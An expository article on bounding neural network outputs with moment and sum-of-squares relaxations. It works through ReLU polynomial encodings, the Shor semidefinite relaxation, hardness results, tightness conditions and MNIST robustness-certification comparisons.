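# Moment and sum-of-squares hierarchies for bounding the outputs of neural networks

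## How does bounding a neural network become a polynomial problem?

Once training has fixed its weights, a neural network is a function that maps one list of numbers to another. Neural network verification means proving a statement about that function for every input in some set, which testing cannot do when the set is infinite. Most such statements amount to an upper bound on one output quantity. The moment-SOS (sum-of-squares) hierarchy is a general method for computing such bounds when the quantities involved obey polynomial equations and inequalities. Magron and Wang (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, trace it to work that Jean B. Lasserre published in 2001, and it is often named after him. It is a sequence of increasingly large convex optimization problems, each giving a bound at least as tight as the one before. It applies to neural networks because the ReLU, a very common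 building block, has an exact polynomial description.

### The verification problem

Consider an image classifier that gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Take an image that it labels correctly, and let every pixel change by at most some small amount $\varepsilon$. The allowed inputs $u$ then form a box, with a lower limit $\underline{u}_i$ and an upper limit $\overline{u}_i$ for each coordinate. Now choose one wrong class. Let $c$ be the vector with $+1$ in the position of that wrong class, $-1$ in the position of the right class and zeros elsewhere, so that $c^\top y$ is the margin by which the wrong class beats the right one when the network's output is $y$. The verification problem is to find

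$$\gamma^* = \max\{\, c^\top y \;:\; \underline{u} \le u \le \overline{u},\; y \text{ is the network's output at } u \,\}.$$

If $\gamma^*$ is negative, the right class outscores this wrong class everywhere in the box, so no allowed change to the image can cause this particular error. With ten classes, checking one image takes nine such problems. A proven upper bound on $\gamma^*$ is enough if it is negative, and Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) treat such a bound as a certificate of robustness in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*.

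Other safety questions take the same form. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, from an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other properties, that the networks' advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is sufficiently far away. When the safe outputs form a region with flat faces, checking safety means maximizing one linear function of the outputs for each face.

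### Writing a ReLU network as polynomials

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. In the notation of Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, it starts from $x^0 = u$ and repeats two steps for $k = 0, \dots, \ell-1$:

$$v^k = W^k x^k + b^k, \qquad x^{k+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(v^k),$$

and then returns $y = W^\ell x^\ell + b^\ell$. The matrices $W^k$ hold the weights and the vectors $b^k$ the biases. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(v) = \max(0, v)$ acts on each neuron's input $v$ separately: it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Everything else in the calculation is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, so the ReLU is the only obstacle to treating the network with ordinary linear methods.

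Raghunathan and colleagues built their method on the observation that $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ holds exactly when

$$x \ge 0, \qquad x - v \ge 0, \qquad x(x - v) = 0.$$

The ReLU output satisfies all three conditions. If $v \ge 0$, then $x = v$, so $x \ge 0$, $x - v = 0$ and the product $x(x-v)$ is zero. If $v < 0$, then $x = 0$, so $x - v = -v > 0$ and the product is again zero. Conversely, suppose that a pair $(v, x)$ satisfies all three conditions. The equation $x(x-v) = 0$ implies that $x = 0$ or $x = v$. If $x = 0$, then $x - v \ge 0$ gives $v \le 0$, so zero is the correct ReLU output. If $x = v$, then $x \ge 0$ gives $v \ge 0$, so $v$ is the correct output.

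Every condition is needed. Without $x(x-v)=0$, the remaining conditions would allow $v = 1$, $x = 50$, and without $x \ge 0$, the rest would allow $v = x = -3$.

The input box is polynomial already, and one can also write it in quadratic form as $(u_i - \underline{u}_i)(u_i - \overline{u}_i) \le 0$, which turns out to be useful below. So a 300-neuron network becomes 600 linear inequalities and 300 quadratic equations, plus the affine equations between layers and the box. Maximizing $c^\top y$ subject to these is a polynomial optimization problem, and its optimum is exactly $\gamma^*$, with no approximation so far. (The derivative of the ReLU has a polynomial description too, which *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020) uses to bound how strongly a network can magnify a change in its input.)

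### Decided and undecided neurons

Over a small box of inputs, many neurons stay on one linear piece of the ReLU. Interval arithmetic finds them with the least computation. Suppose a neuron computes $v = 2u_1 - u_2 + b$ and both inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$. Then $2u_1 - u_2$ lies between $-3$ and $3$. If $b = 4$, then $v$ lies in $[1, 7]$, so the ReLU outputs $x = v$. If $b = -5$, then $v$ lies in $[-8, -2]$, so $x = 0$. If $b = 0.5$, then $v$ lies in $[-2.5, 3.5]$ and either case can occur. The first two neurons are decided, and the third is undecided, or "unstable" in much of the literature. The intervals for one layer's outputs then serve as the input box for the next layer.

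Neurons that are always on or always off can be eliminated from the problem. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) does this explicitly for networks with one hidden layer. Neurons that are always off contribute nothing, and neurons that are always on merge into the linear part of the objective. Quadratic equations remain only for neurons that can be either on or off.

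Interval arithmetic gives valid but loose bounds because it treats neurons that share an input as if they could vary independently. Take $u$ between $-1$ and $1$ and two neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$. Their sum is $|u|$, which never exceeds 1, but each neuron can reach 1, so interval arithmetic puts the sum in $[0, 2]$. A neuron in the next layer with input $1.5 - |u|$ then gets the interval $[-0.5, 1.5]$ and counts as undecided, although it is always on. Interval arithmetic never classifies an undecided neuron as decided, but its error grows with depth. On networks for MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) reports that plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable (undecided) neurons in the third layer by up to 128.5%, and that a refined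 version cut this to under 36.8%.

### Why the undecided neurons make the problem hard

If every neuron is decided, the network is an affine function on the box, and setting each input to the upper end of its range if its coefficient is positive, or to the lower end if it is negative, gives the maximum. If $U$ neurons are undecided, there are $2^U$ ways to assume each one is on or off. Each combination makes the network affine and adds linear inequalities ($v \ge 0$ for the neurons assumed on, $v \le 0$ for those assumed off), so maximizing the output becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The largest of the $2^U$ answers is $\gamma^*$.

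By this argument, all of the difficulty comes from the undecided neurons. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, conclude from it that verification takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. The worst case still grows exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, $U$. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) puts it on the order of $2^U$ subproblems for exact verifiers that handle the on and off cases separately, so each neuron that tighter intervals can settle halves the worst case. With 300 undecided neurons, $2^U$ is about $10^{90}$.

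Even a cleverer method probably can't avoid the enumeration in general, because exact ReLU verification is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues first proved. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfies given linear conditions on the network's input and output. NP-completeness means that a correct "yes" has a short proof, but that a fast algorithm for the problem would also give fast algorithms for a huge class of problems for which nobody has one. Katz and colleagues translate a logical formula into a network. Each clause of the formula requires at least one of three terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$ to be true, which a single ReLU can express, since $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds these values to count the satisfied clauses, so its output can reach the total number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution.

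Sälzer and Lange found two gaps in the proof. The component meant to force the real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1 does not do so, and the argument for membership in NP did not limit how many digits a solution might need. They repaired both, so the theorem stands, and they proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes a construction that illustrates the difficulty. It starts with any graph and gives each node $i$ an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1. For each edge, the network adds $|x_i - x_j|$ to the output using two ReLUs, as in the example above, both of which are undecided. The output is convex in each input separately, so moving an input to the better of its two endpoints never lowers the output, and the maximum is reached at a point where every $x_i$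 is 0 or 1. There, the output equals the number of edges between nodes at 0 and nodes at 1. Maximizing the network's output therefore solves the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

Later work has ruled out some obvious ways around this hardness. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) showed that simply enumerating a network's linear pieces is essentially the best possible method even when the network has few inputs, assuming a standard conjecture about how long it takes to solve logical formulas. Soltanalian proved, under another standard assumption, that adding random noise to the weights does not make exact verification efficient for every network. Both results concern the worst case, and Soltanalian says explicitly that his theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

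Rewriting the network as polynomials gives access to a systematic family of approximations. It does not remove these difficulties, since polynomial optimization is itself NP-hard.

### Relaxations and semidefinite programs

A relaxation enlarges the set of candidate solutions to make the problem easier to solve. The larger set contains every original candidate, so the maximum over it is an upper bound on the original maximum. Interval arithmetic is a rough relaxation. The relaxations in the moment-SOS hierarchy use matrices instead.

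A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite if $z^\top M z \ge 0$ for every vector $z$, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalue. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & t \\ t & s \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z^\top M z = a^2 + 2abt + b^2 s = (a + bt)^2 + b^2(s - t^2).$$

If $s \ge t^2$, both terms on the right are non-negative for all $a$ and $b$. If $s < t^2$, choosing $a = -t$ and $b = 1$ makes their sum $s - t^2$, which is negative. So this matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when $s \ge t^2$.

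A semidefinite program (SDP) optimizes a linear function of a matrix's entries, subject to linear constraints on those entries and the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. SDPs are convex and have good numerical solvers. An SDP cannot impose $s = t^2$, but it can impose $s \ge t^2$, so the approach replaces the equality with the inequality.

A toy problem shows how the relaxation can loosen a bound. Suppose we maximize $t$ subject to $t^2 \ge 1$ and $-2 \le t \le \tfrac12$. Only values from $-2$ to $-1$ qualify, so the maximum is $-1$. The range of $t$ can be written as $(t+2)(t-\tfrac12) \le 0$, which expands to $t^2 + \tfrac32 t - 1 \le 0$. Replacing $t^2$ with $s$ gives two linear constraints, $s \ge 1$ and $s + \tfrac32 t - 1 \le 0$, plus the nonlinear condition $s = t^2$. The relaxation weakens that condition to "$M$ is positive semidefinite", which means $s \ge t^2$.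 The linear constraints give $\tfrac32 t \le 1 - s \le 0$, so $t \le 0$. The pair $t = 0$, $s = 1$ satisfies all the relaxed constraints, so the SDP's maximum is 0 instead of $-1$.

That bound is correct, since $-1 \le 0$, but it is off by 1. No real number gives the pair $t = 0$, $s = 1$, because the square of 0 is not 1. However, a distribution with half its weight on $t = 1$ and half on $t = -1$ has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. The value $t = 1$ violates the range constraint, but $t = -1$ satisfies it with enough slack that the constraint holds on average. Much of the looseness in SDP bounds for networks arises in the same way, from constraints that hold only on average.

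If we apply the same replacement to a ReLU network, with one matrix entry for each product of two variables, we get the Shor relaxation, which is the first level of the hierarchy.

### Sound, tight, complete

A bound is sound if it is never below the true maximum, and tight if it equals the true maximum. Every relaxation gives a sound bound by construction. In the toy problem, the bound of 0 is sound but not tight. It proves that $t$ is always below $0.1$, but it can't prove that $t$ is always below $-0.5$, although that is also true.

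A complete verifier always finds either an input that violates the property or a proof that none exists. Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, is a complete verifier that extends a standard method for linear programs and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when necessary. Its running time can still grow exponentially. Raghunathan and colleagues noted in 2018 that earlier exact methods could take several hours or longer on a single input, even for networks with around 100 hidden units, though they also pointed to concurrent work that was scaling up exact verification considerably.

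An incomplete verifier computes only an upper bound on the margin. If the bound is negative, the property holds. Otherwise, there may be a real counterexample or the bound may be too loose, and the bound alone does not determine which. Splitting undecided neurons into cases and bounding each case separately can make the verifier complete, but this brings back the exponential worst case. Each fixed order of the moment-SOS hierarchy is an incomplete verifier, and raising the order can tighten its bound without splitting any neurons.

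## What does the first-order relaxation give, and where does it fall short?

Raghunathan and colleagues derived the first-order relaxation for ReLU networks in 2018 by applying a standard technique for quadratic problems. The result is known as the Shor relaxation, after the mathematician Naum Shor.

### From the network to one matrix

Collect the number 1, the network's inputs and the outputs of all its ReLU neurons in one vector,

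$$z = (1, u_1, \dots, u_n, x_1, \dots, x_N)^\top,$$

and form the matrix $M = zz^\top$, whose entries are the products of pairs of entries of $z$. The first row of $M$ contains 1 and the variables themselves, and the other rows contain products such as $u_1^2$ and $u_1x_3$. The neuron inputs $v_j$ need no entries of their own, because each is an affine function of the layer before.

Every condition that describes the network has degree at most two, so each is a linear condition on the entries of $M$. For instance, if $v_1 = 2u_1 - u_2 + b$, the equation $x_1(x_1 - v_1) = 0$ requires the entry for $x_1^2$ to equal twice the entry for $u_1x_1$, minus the entry for $u_2x_1$, plus $b$ times the entry for $x_1$.

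A symmetric matrix has the form $zz^\top$, with a $z$ that starts with 1, exactly when its top-left entry is 1, it is positive semidefinite, and it has rank one (all its columns are multiples of a single vector). If we keep all of these requirements, the matrix problem is equivalent to the original one. The rank condition is the only one that isn't convex, and the Shor relaxation drops it. Writing $\mathbb{E}[p]$ for the entry of $M$ that stands in the place of $p$, what remains is the semidefinite program

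$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_M\;\; & \mathbb{E}[c^\top y] \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \mathbb{E}[x_j] \ge 0,\quad \mathbb{E}[x_j] \ge \mathbb{E}[v_j],\quad \mathbb{E}[x_j^2] = \mathbb{E}[x_j v_j] \quad \text{for every neuron } j,\\
& \mathbb{E}[u_i^2] \le (\underline{u}_i + \overline{u}_i)\,\mathbb{E}[u_i] - \underline{u}_i\overline{u}_i \quad \text{for every input } i,\\
& M_{11} = 1,\quad M \text{ positive semidefinite.}
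\end{aligned}
$$

The expectation notation can be taken literally, because any positive semidefinite $M$ with $M_{11} = 1$ is the table of averages $\mathbb{E}[z_iz_j]$ for some random vector, such as a Gaussian one with a suitable mean and covariance. The relaxation therefore maximizes over probability distributions on inputs and neuron values, and these distributions need to satisfy the network's conditions only on average, as in the toy problem. In the hierarchy, $M$ is called the moment matrix of order 1.

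### What the bound looks like geometrically

Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products, so we can represent 1, each input and each neuron by a vector. Let the unit vector $\mathbf{e}$ represent 1, and let $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{x}$ represent a neuron's input and output. Then $\mathbb{E}[x] = \mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is the component of $\mathbf{x}$ along $\mathbf{e}$, and $\mathbb{E}[v^2] = \|\mathbf{v}\|^2$.

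In this picture, which Raghunathan and colleagues used to explain their relaxation, the equation $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \mathbb{E}[xv]$ becomes $\mathbf{x}\cdot(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v}) = 0$. So $\mathbf{x}$ is at a right angle to $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v}$, which places it on the sphere with center $\mathbf{v}/2$ and radius $\|\mathbf{v}\|/2$. The point of that sphere farthest along $\mathbf{e}$ gives what I will call the sphere bound:

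$$\mathbb{E}[x] \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[v] + \|\mathbf{v}\|\big).$$

If $\mathbf{v}$ is parallel to $\mathbf{e}$, then $\|\mathbf{v}\| = |\mathbb{E}[v]|$ and the right side is exactly $\max(0, \mathbb{E}[v])$. For a fixed mean, $\mathbf{v}$ gets longer as it tilts away from $\mathbf{e}$, and the bound gets looser. The box constraint has to be in its quadratic form because the linear constraints $\underline{u}_i \le \mathbb{E}[u_i] \le \overline{u}_i$ don't limit the length of the input vectors, so with them alone the bound could be infinite.

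The first-order relaxation can be loose even for a single neuron. If $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ with $u$ between $-5$ and $1$, the true maximum of $x$ is 1. The box constraint is $\mathbb{E}[u^2] \le 5 - 4\,\mathbb{E}[u]$, so $\mathbb{E}[u] = \tfrac14$ allows $\|\mathbf{u}\| = 2$. The sphere bound then permits $\mathbb{E}[x] = \tfrac12(\tfrac14 + 2) = \tfrac98$, which exceeds the true maximum.

The simpler linear programming (LP) relaxation is exact in that case. It keeps $x \ge 0$ and $x \ge v$ and bounds $x$ above by the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval of $v$, so the allowed pairs $(v, x)$ fill a triangle. On $[-5, 1]$, the largest $x$ in the triangle is 1. As Raghunathan and colleagues note, the LP is tighter than the SDP for a ReLU in isolation, but the SDP is tighter when several neurons share inputs.

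Their example, after rescaling, maximizes $x_1 + x_2$ over two inputs in $[-1, 1]$, where $x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2)$ and $x_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2)$. The true maximum is 2. Both neuron inputs range over $[-2, 2]$, so the LP allows $x_1$ up to $\tfrac12(u_1 + u_2 + 2)$ and $x_2$ up to $\tfrac12(u_1 - u_2 + 2)$, and its maximum is 3, at $u_1 = 1$, $u_2 = 0$. In the SDP, the squared lengths of $\mathbf{u}_1 + \mathbf{u}_2$ and $\mathbf{u}_1 - \mathbf{u}_2$ sum to $2\|\mathbf{u}_1\|^2 + 2\|\mathbf{u}_2\|^2 \le 4$. The two vectors therefore can't both have length 2, and their lengths sum to at most $2\sqrt2$. The sphere bound then gives $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$, which the SDP attains when $\mathbf{u}_1 = \mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $\mathbf{e}$.

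This coupling matters more as the layer grows. Raghunathan and colleagues considered $d$ inputs in $[-1, 1]$ and $m$ neurons with random sign weights, and bounded the sum of the neurons' outputs. The LP allows every input to be 0 while each neuron outputs $d/2$, so its bound is at least $md/2$. With high probability, the SDP bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt{d} + d\sqrt{m}$. For $m = d$, the SDP bound therefore grows at most like $d^{1.5}$, while the LP bound grows at least like $d^2$.

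### Two copies of the same neuron

Now let $u$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, let $x_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ and $x_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, and maximize $x_1 - x_2$. The neurons are identical, so the true maximum is 0, but the Shor relaxation gives $\tfrac12$.

To see that $\tfrac12$ is possible, take the following matrix, with rows and columns in the order $1, u, x_1, x_2$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \tfrac12 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & \tfrac12 & 0\\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

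For any vector $(a, b, c, d)$, the quadratic form of $M$ equals $(a + \tfrac c2)^2 + (b + \tfrac c2)^2$, so $M$ is positive semidefinite. The mean of $u$ is 0 and its mean square is 1, which satisfies the box constraint. The mean of $x_1$, its mean square and its average product with $u$ are all $\tfrac12$, which satisfies all three ReLU conditions. All entries for $x_2$ are zero, and $\mathbb{E}[x_2] \ge \mathbb{E}[u]$ holds because both sides are 0.

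This matrix comes from the toy problem's distribution, which puts half its weight on $u = 1$ and half on $u = -1$. The first neuron's output is correct in both cases. The second neuron outputs 0 in both, which is wrong when $u = 1$, but the slack in $x_2 \ge u$ at $u = -1$ offsets the violation, so the constraint holds on average. Adding the bounds $0 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1$ in the same quadratic form would not help, since this matrix satisfies them too.

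No other matrix does better. Write $t = \mathbb{E}[u]$. The box gives $\|\mathbf{u}\| \le 1$, so the sphere bound gives $\mathbb{E}[x_1] \le \tfrac12(1 + t)$, while the linear conditions give $\mathbb{E}[x_2] \ge \max(0, t)$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1 - x_2] \;\le\; \tfrac12(1 + t) - \max(0, t) \;=\; \tfrac12(1 - |t|) \;\le\; \tfrac12.$$

There is also a purely algebraic proof, which one can check by multiplying out:

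$$\tfrac12 - (x_1 - x_2) = \tfrac14(1 + u - 2x_1)^2 + \tfrac14(1 - u^2) + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12(x_2 - u) - x_1(x_1 - u).$$

The right side consists of a square, three quantities that the constraints make non-negative, and one that they make zero, each multiplied by a constant. So the left side is never negative when the constraints hold.

In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) obtain a bound of this kind with a method called DeepSDP. It describes the inputs and activation functions by quadratic inequalities and searches for constant multipliers that combine them into a proof. This way of deriving one quadratic inequality from others is called the S-procedure, and they took it from control theory.

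DeepSDP can also use a constraint that the 2018 relaxation lacks. As *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, a 2019 paper on the same approach, points out, describing each neuron separately ignores the fact that all neurons apply the same function. The ReLU's slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so for any two neurons $i$ and $j$,

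$$(x_i - x_j)^2 \le (x_i - x_j)(v_i - v_j).$$

In the example, both neurons have the input $u$, so the right side is 0. Then $\mathbb{E}[(x_1 - x_2)^2] \le 0$, and since the square of a mean never exceeds the mean square, $\mathbb{E}[x_1 - x_2] = 0$. This closes the gap without enlarging the matrix. In this example, then, a higher order can improve on the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues but not on DeepSDP with this constraint. In experiments too, the size of an improvement depends on which quadratic constraints the first-order baseline includes.

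### When the first order is already exact

The first-order bound is exact for some networks with one hidden layer. Azuma and colleagues proved this in a 2025 paper for a single neuron whose input is an affine function of variables in an interval or a box. They also proved it for variables that range over an ellipsoid, the set where $(u - u_c)^\top Q^{-1}(u - u_c) \le 1$ for a center $u_c$ and a positive definite matrix $Q$; their 2026 restatement gives this case for a single neuron. Their third case is a whole layer over a box with a diagonal weight matrix. Each neuron then has its own input variable, so the problem splits into separate one-neuron problems whose bounds add up.

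These cases need an extra condition for the plain Shor relaxation. The interval $[-5, 1]$ is both a box and an ellipsoid in one dimension, but the bound for the single neuron on it was $\tfrac98$ instead of 1, so tightness must depend on how lopsided the interval is. For the maximum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ over an interval from $l < 0$ to $h > 0$, the condition is $|l| \le 3h$. The sphere bound is a concave function of $\mathbb{E}[u]$ that is exact at $\mathbb{E}[u] = h$, and it peaks there if and only if this condition holds.

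The relaxation can fail to be exact for two neurons that share an input, even on a symmetric interval, because the objective may increase with one neuron's output and decrease with the other's. In the example with two copies, moving $\mathbb{E}[u]$ from 1 down to 0 lowers the smallest allowed $\mathbb{E}[x_2]$ by 1, but it lowers the bound on $x_1$ by only $\tfrac12$, because $\mathbf{u}$ can tilt and keep its length. A tilted $\mathbf{u}$ therefore gives a better objective value than any genuine input. Azuma and colleagues identify this interaction between two neurons as the difficulty that the diagonal case avoids, and their 2026 paper uses the second-order relaxation to handle it.

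Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, asked when the relaxation is tight for a different problem. Instead of the largest output, he looked for the input closest to a given $\hat u$ whose output lies within a distance $\rho$ of a target $\hat x$. The relaxation of this problem gives a lower bound on the distance. For one neuron, Zhang proved that it is tight if and only if

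$$\rho \ge |\hat x| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho < \frac{\hat x}{1 - \min(0, \hat u/\hat x)}.$$

He calls a relaxation tight only if its solution is unique and has rank one. This is stricter than requiring the correct optimal value, and he requires it because only then does the solution also give the optimal input. For $\hat x = 1$ and $\hat u = -2$, the relaxation is loose for $\rho$ from $\tfrac13$ up to 1. At $\rho = \tfrac12$, the nearest feasible input is $u = \tfrac12$, at a distance of 2.5, while the relaxation gives a distance of $\sqrt6 \approx 2.45$.

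Zhang's proof uses the same vectors as before. Eliminating $\mathbf{x}$ leaves a condition that confines $\mathbf{u}$ to a region bounded by a hyperboloid (a rotated hyperbola) whose axis points along $\mathbf{e}$. The relaxation finds the point of this region nearest to $\hat u\,\mathbf{e}$. If that point lies on the axis, it corresponds to a real input. When $\hat u\,\mathbf{e}$ is far below the tip of the hyperboloid, however, the sides are closer than the tip because they curve down toward $\hat u\,\mathbf{e}$.

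For a hidden layer with weight matrix $W$, Zhang's result is a sufficient condition. The relaxation is tight if $\hat u$ already produces an output within $\rho$ of the target, which makes the distance 0, or if

$$\rho < \frac{\hat x_{\min}}{2(1 + \kappa)} \quad\text{and}\quad \|W\hat u - \hat x\|_\infty < \frac{\hat x_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty,$$

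where $\hat x_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target. The number $\kappa$ exists only if $WW^\top$ is invertible, so no neuron's weights may be a combination of the others'. Two copies of one neuron violate this, and so does any layer with more neurons than inputs.

This theorem is about hitting a target, while verification usually concerns a linear margin. A ball of growing radius approaches the half-space in which the wrong class has the higher score, but the guarantee for small $\rho$ does not carry over to the linear margin. Zhang describes the linear-margin relaxation as often loose in practice.

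### More than one layer

Adding a layer can loosen the relaxation even when it doesn't change the function. Zhang gives the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(u))$, which equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ for every $u$. In his target problem, the second ReLU replaces a ball constraint on the first neuron's vector with a hyperboloid constraint, and the true solution is then generally no longer optimal for the relaxation.

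The same thing happens when we bound outputs. Let $u$ lie between $-1$ and $1$ and maximize $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \tfrac12 u$, whose true maximum is $\tfrac12$. With one layer, the sphere bound gives $\tfrac12(t + 1) - \tfrac12 t = \tfrac12$, which is exact. Now write the same function as $y - \tfrac12 u$ with $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. In the plane, with $\mathbf{e} = (1, 0)$, the vectors

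$$\mathbf{u} = \big(-\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}\big), \qquad \mathbf{x} = \big(0, \tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}\big), \qquad \mathbf{y} = \big(\tfrac{\sqrt2}{4}, \tfrac{\sqrt2}{4}\big)$$

satisfy every condition of the relaxation and give $\tfrac{\sqrt2}{4} + \tfrac{\sqrt2}{4} \approx 0.71$. Each layer allows the vector to turn part of the way back toward $\mathbf{e}$, and two partial turns lose less length than one large one. DeepSDP's slope constraint does not exclude this point, since $(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{x})\cdot(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{u})$ and $\|\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{x}\|^2$ are both $\tfrac14$. Fazlyab and colleagues consider such constraints particularly effective for deep networks, but here they achieve nothing.

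Interval bounds on the hidden neuron tighten the relaxation. Since $x$ lies between 0 and 1, we can add the constraint $\mathbb{E}[x^2] \le \mathbb{E}[x]$, which rules out the vectors above, for which $\mathbb{E}[x] = 0$ and $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \tfrac12$. The best value falls to $\tfrac58$, which is still too high. Raghunathan and colleagues put constraints of this type on every layer, with limits from interval arithmetic, and found that without them the relaxation failed to certify more than 90% of test images. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) add the LP's triangle constraints and other linear cuts to the same first-order SDP with layerwise bounds, and report that the relaxation becomes increasingly loose with depth.

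In experiments on his target problem, Zhang trained a convolutional network on MNIST and solved 1,000 instances of the relaxation at each radius, using one image as the starting point and the network's output on another as the target. The solutions had rank one in up to 100% of cases for the first layer alone and in 0% for two or more layers. The local solver he used for this network can miss a rank-one solution even if one exists, though he reports that it consistently found one whenever the relaxation was tight.

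Even a loose bound can certify an image. Raghunathan and colleagues tested their relaxation on 1,000 MNIST images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared it with the LP and with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that searches for a misclassified input by following the network's gradient. None of the networks had been trained against the SDP itself.

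| Network | PGD attack succeeds | SDP fails to certify | LP fails to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hidden neurons, training against a bound on the gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| 500 hidden neurons, training against an LP bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, training against PGD | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The SDP did better than the LP even on the network that had been trained against an LP bound. It took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with about 5 minutes for the LP. On the deepest network, the true error rate is between 9% and 18%, and part of that range may reflect weaknesses that the attack missed. The images that the SDP could not certify also came closer to being misclassified under attack. After the PGD attack, the correct class led by 1.2 on average for these images, compared with 4.5 for the certified ones.

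## How do higher orders tighten the bound?

At order 1, each constraint only has to hold on average. Higher orders remove much of this freedom by multiplying each constraint by the square of a polynomial before averaging. A square is never negative, so the product is still non-negative wherever the constraint holds, but the square changes how much each point counts in the average.

In the toy problem, which maximizes $t$ subject to $t^2 \ge 1$ and $g(t) = 1 - \tfrac32 t - t^2 \ge 0$, the first-order bound of 0 comes from a distribution with half its weight on $t = 1$ and half on $t = -1$. The first-order relaxation allows this distribution because $g(1) = -\tfrac32$ and $g(-1) = \tfrac32$ average to 0. The second-order relaxation also requires the average of $(t+1)^2 g(t)$ to be nonnegative, as it is for any distribution on allowed points. The factor $(t+1)^2$ is 0 at $t = -1$ and 4 at $t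 = 1$, so the positive value of $g$ at $-1$ no longer offsets the negative value at $1$. The average is $-3$, which rules out this distribution.

### Moments and pseudo-moments

The hierarchy starts from an exact restatement of the problem. Let $K$ be the set of points that satisfy all the constraints. For a network, each point is an allowed input together with the neuron outputs it produces. The largest value of a polynomial $f$ on $K$ equals the largest average of $f$ over all probability distributions on $K$, because no average exceeds the maximum and a distribution with all its weight on a best point attains it. The new problem is linear, since the average depends linearly on the distribution even when $f$ is nonlinear, but it has infinitely many unknowns.

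A distribution affects the average of a polynomial only through its moments, which are the averages of monomials (products of powers of the variables, such as $u^2x_1$). The unknowns in the relaxation of order $d$ are the moments of degree up to $2d$, and they must satisfy conditions that hold for the moments of every distribution on $K$. As before, $\mathbb{E}[p]$ denotes the number that stands for the average of $p$. It is linear in $p$, so $\mathbb{E}[3u^2 - x_1] = 3\,\mathbb{E}[u^2] - \mathbb{E}[x_1]$. Numbers that satisfy the conditions may not be the moments of any distribution on $K$, and from order 2 onward they may not be the moments of any distribution at all, so they are called pseudo-moments.

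The moment matrix of order $d$ has one row and one column for each monomial of degree at most $d$, and the entry in row $p$ and column $q$ is $\mathbb{E}[pq]$. With three variables $u, x_1, x_2$, the order-1 matrix has rows for $1, u, x_1, x_2$ and is 4 by 4. At order 2 the rows are

$$1,\quad u,\; x_1,\; x_2,\quad u^2,\; ux_1,\; ux_2,\; x_1^2,\; x_1x_2,\; x_2^2,$$

and the matrix is 10 by 10. If a vector $a$ holds the coefficients of a polynomial $q$, then $a^\top M a = \mathbb{E}[q^2]$. So requiring $M$ to be positive semidefinite means requiring $\mathbb{E}[q^2] \ge 0$ for every polynomial $q$ of degree at most $d$.

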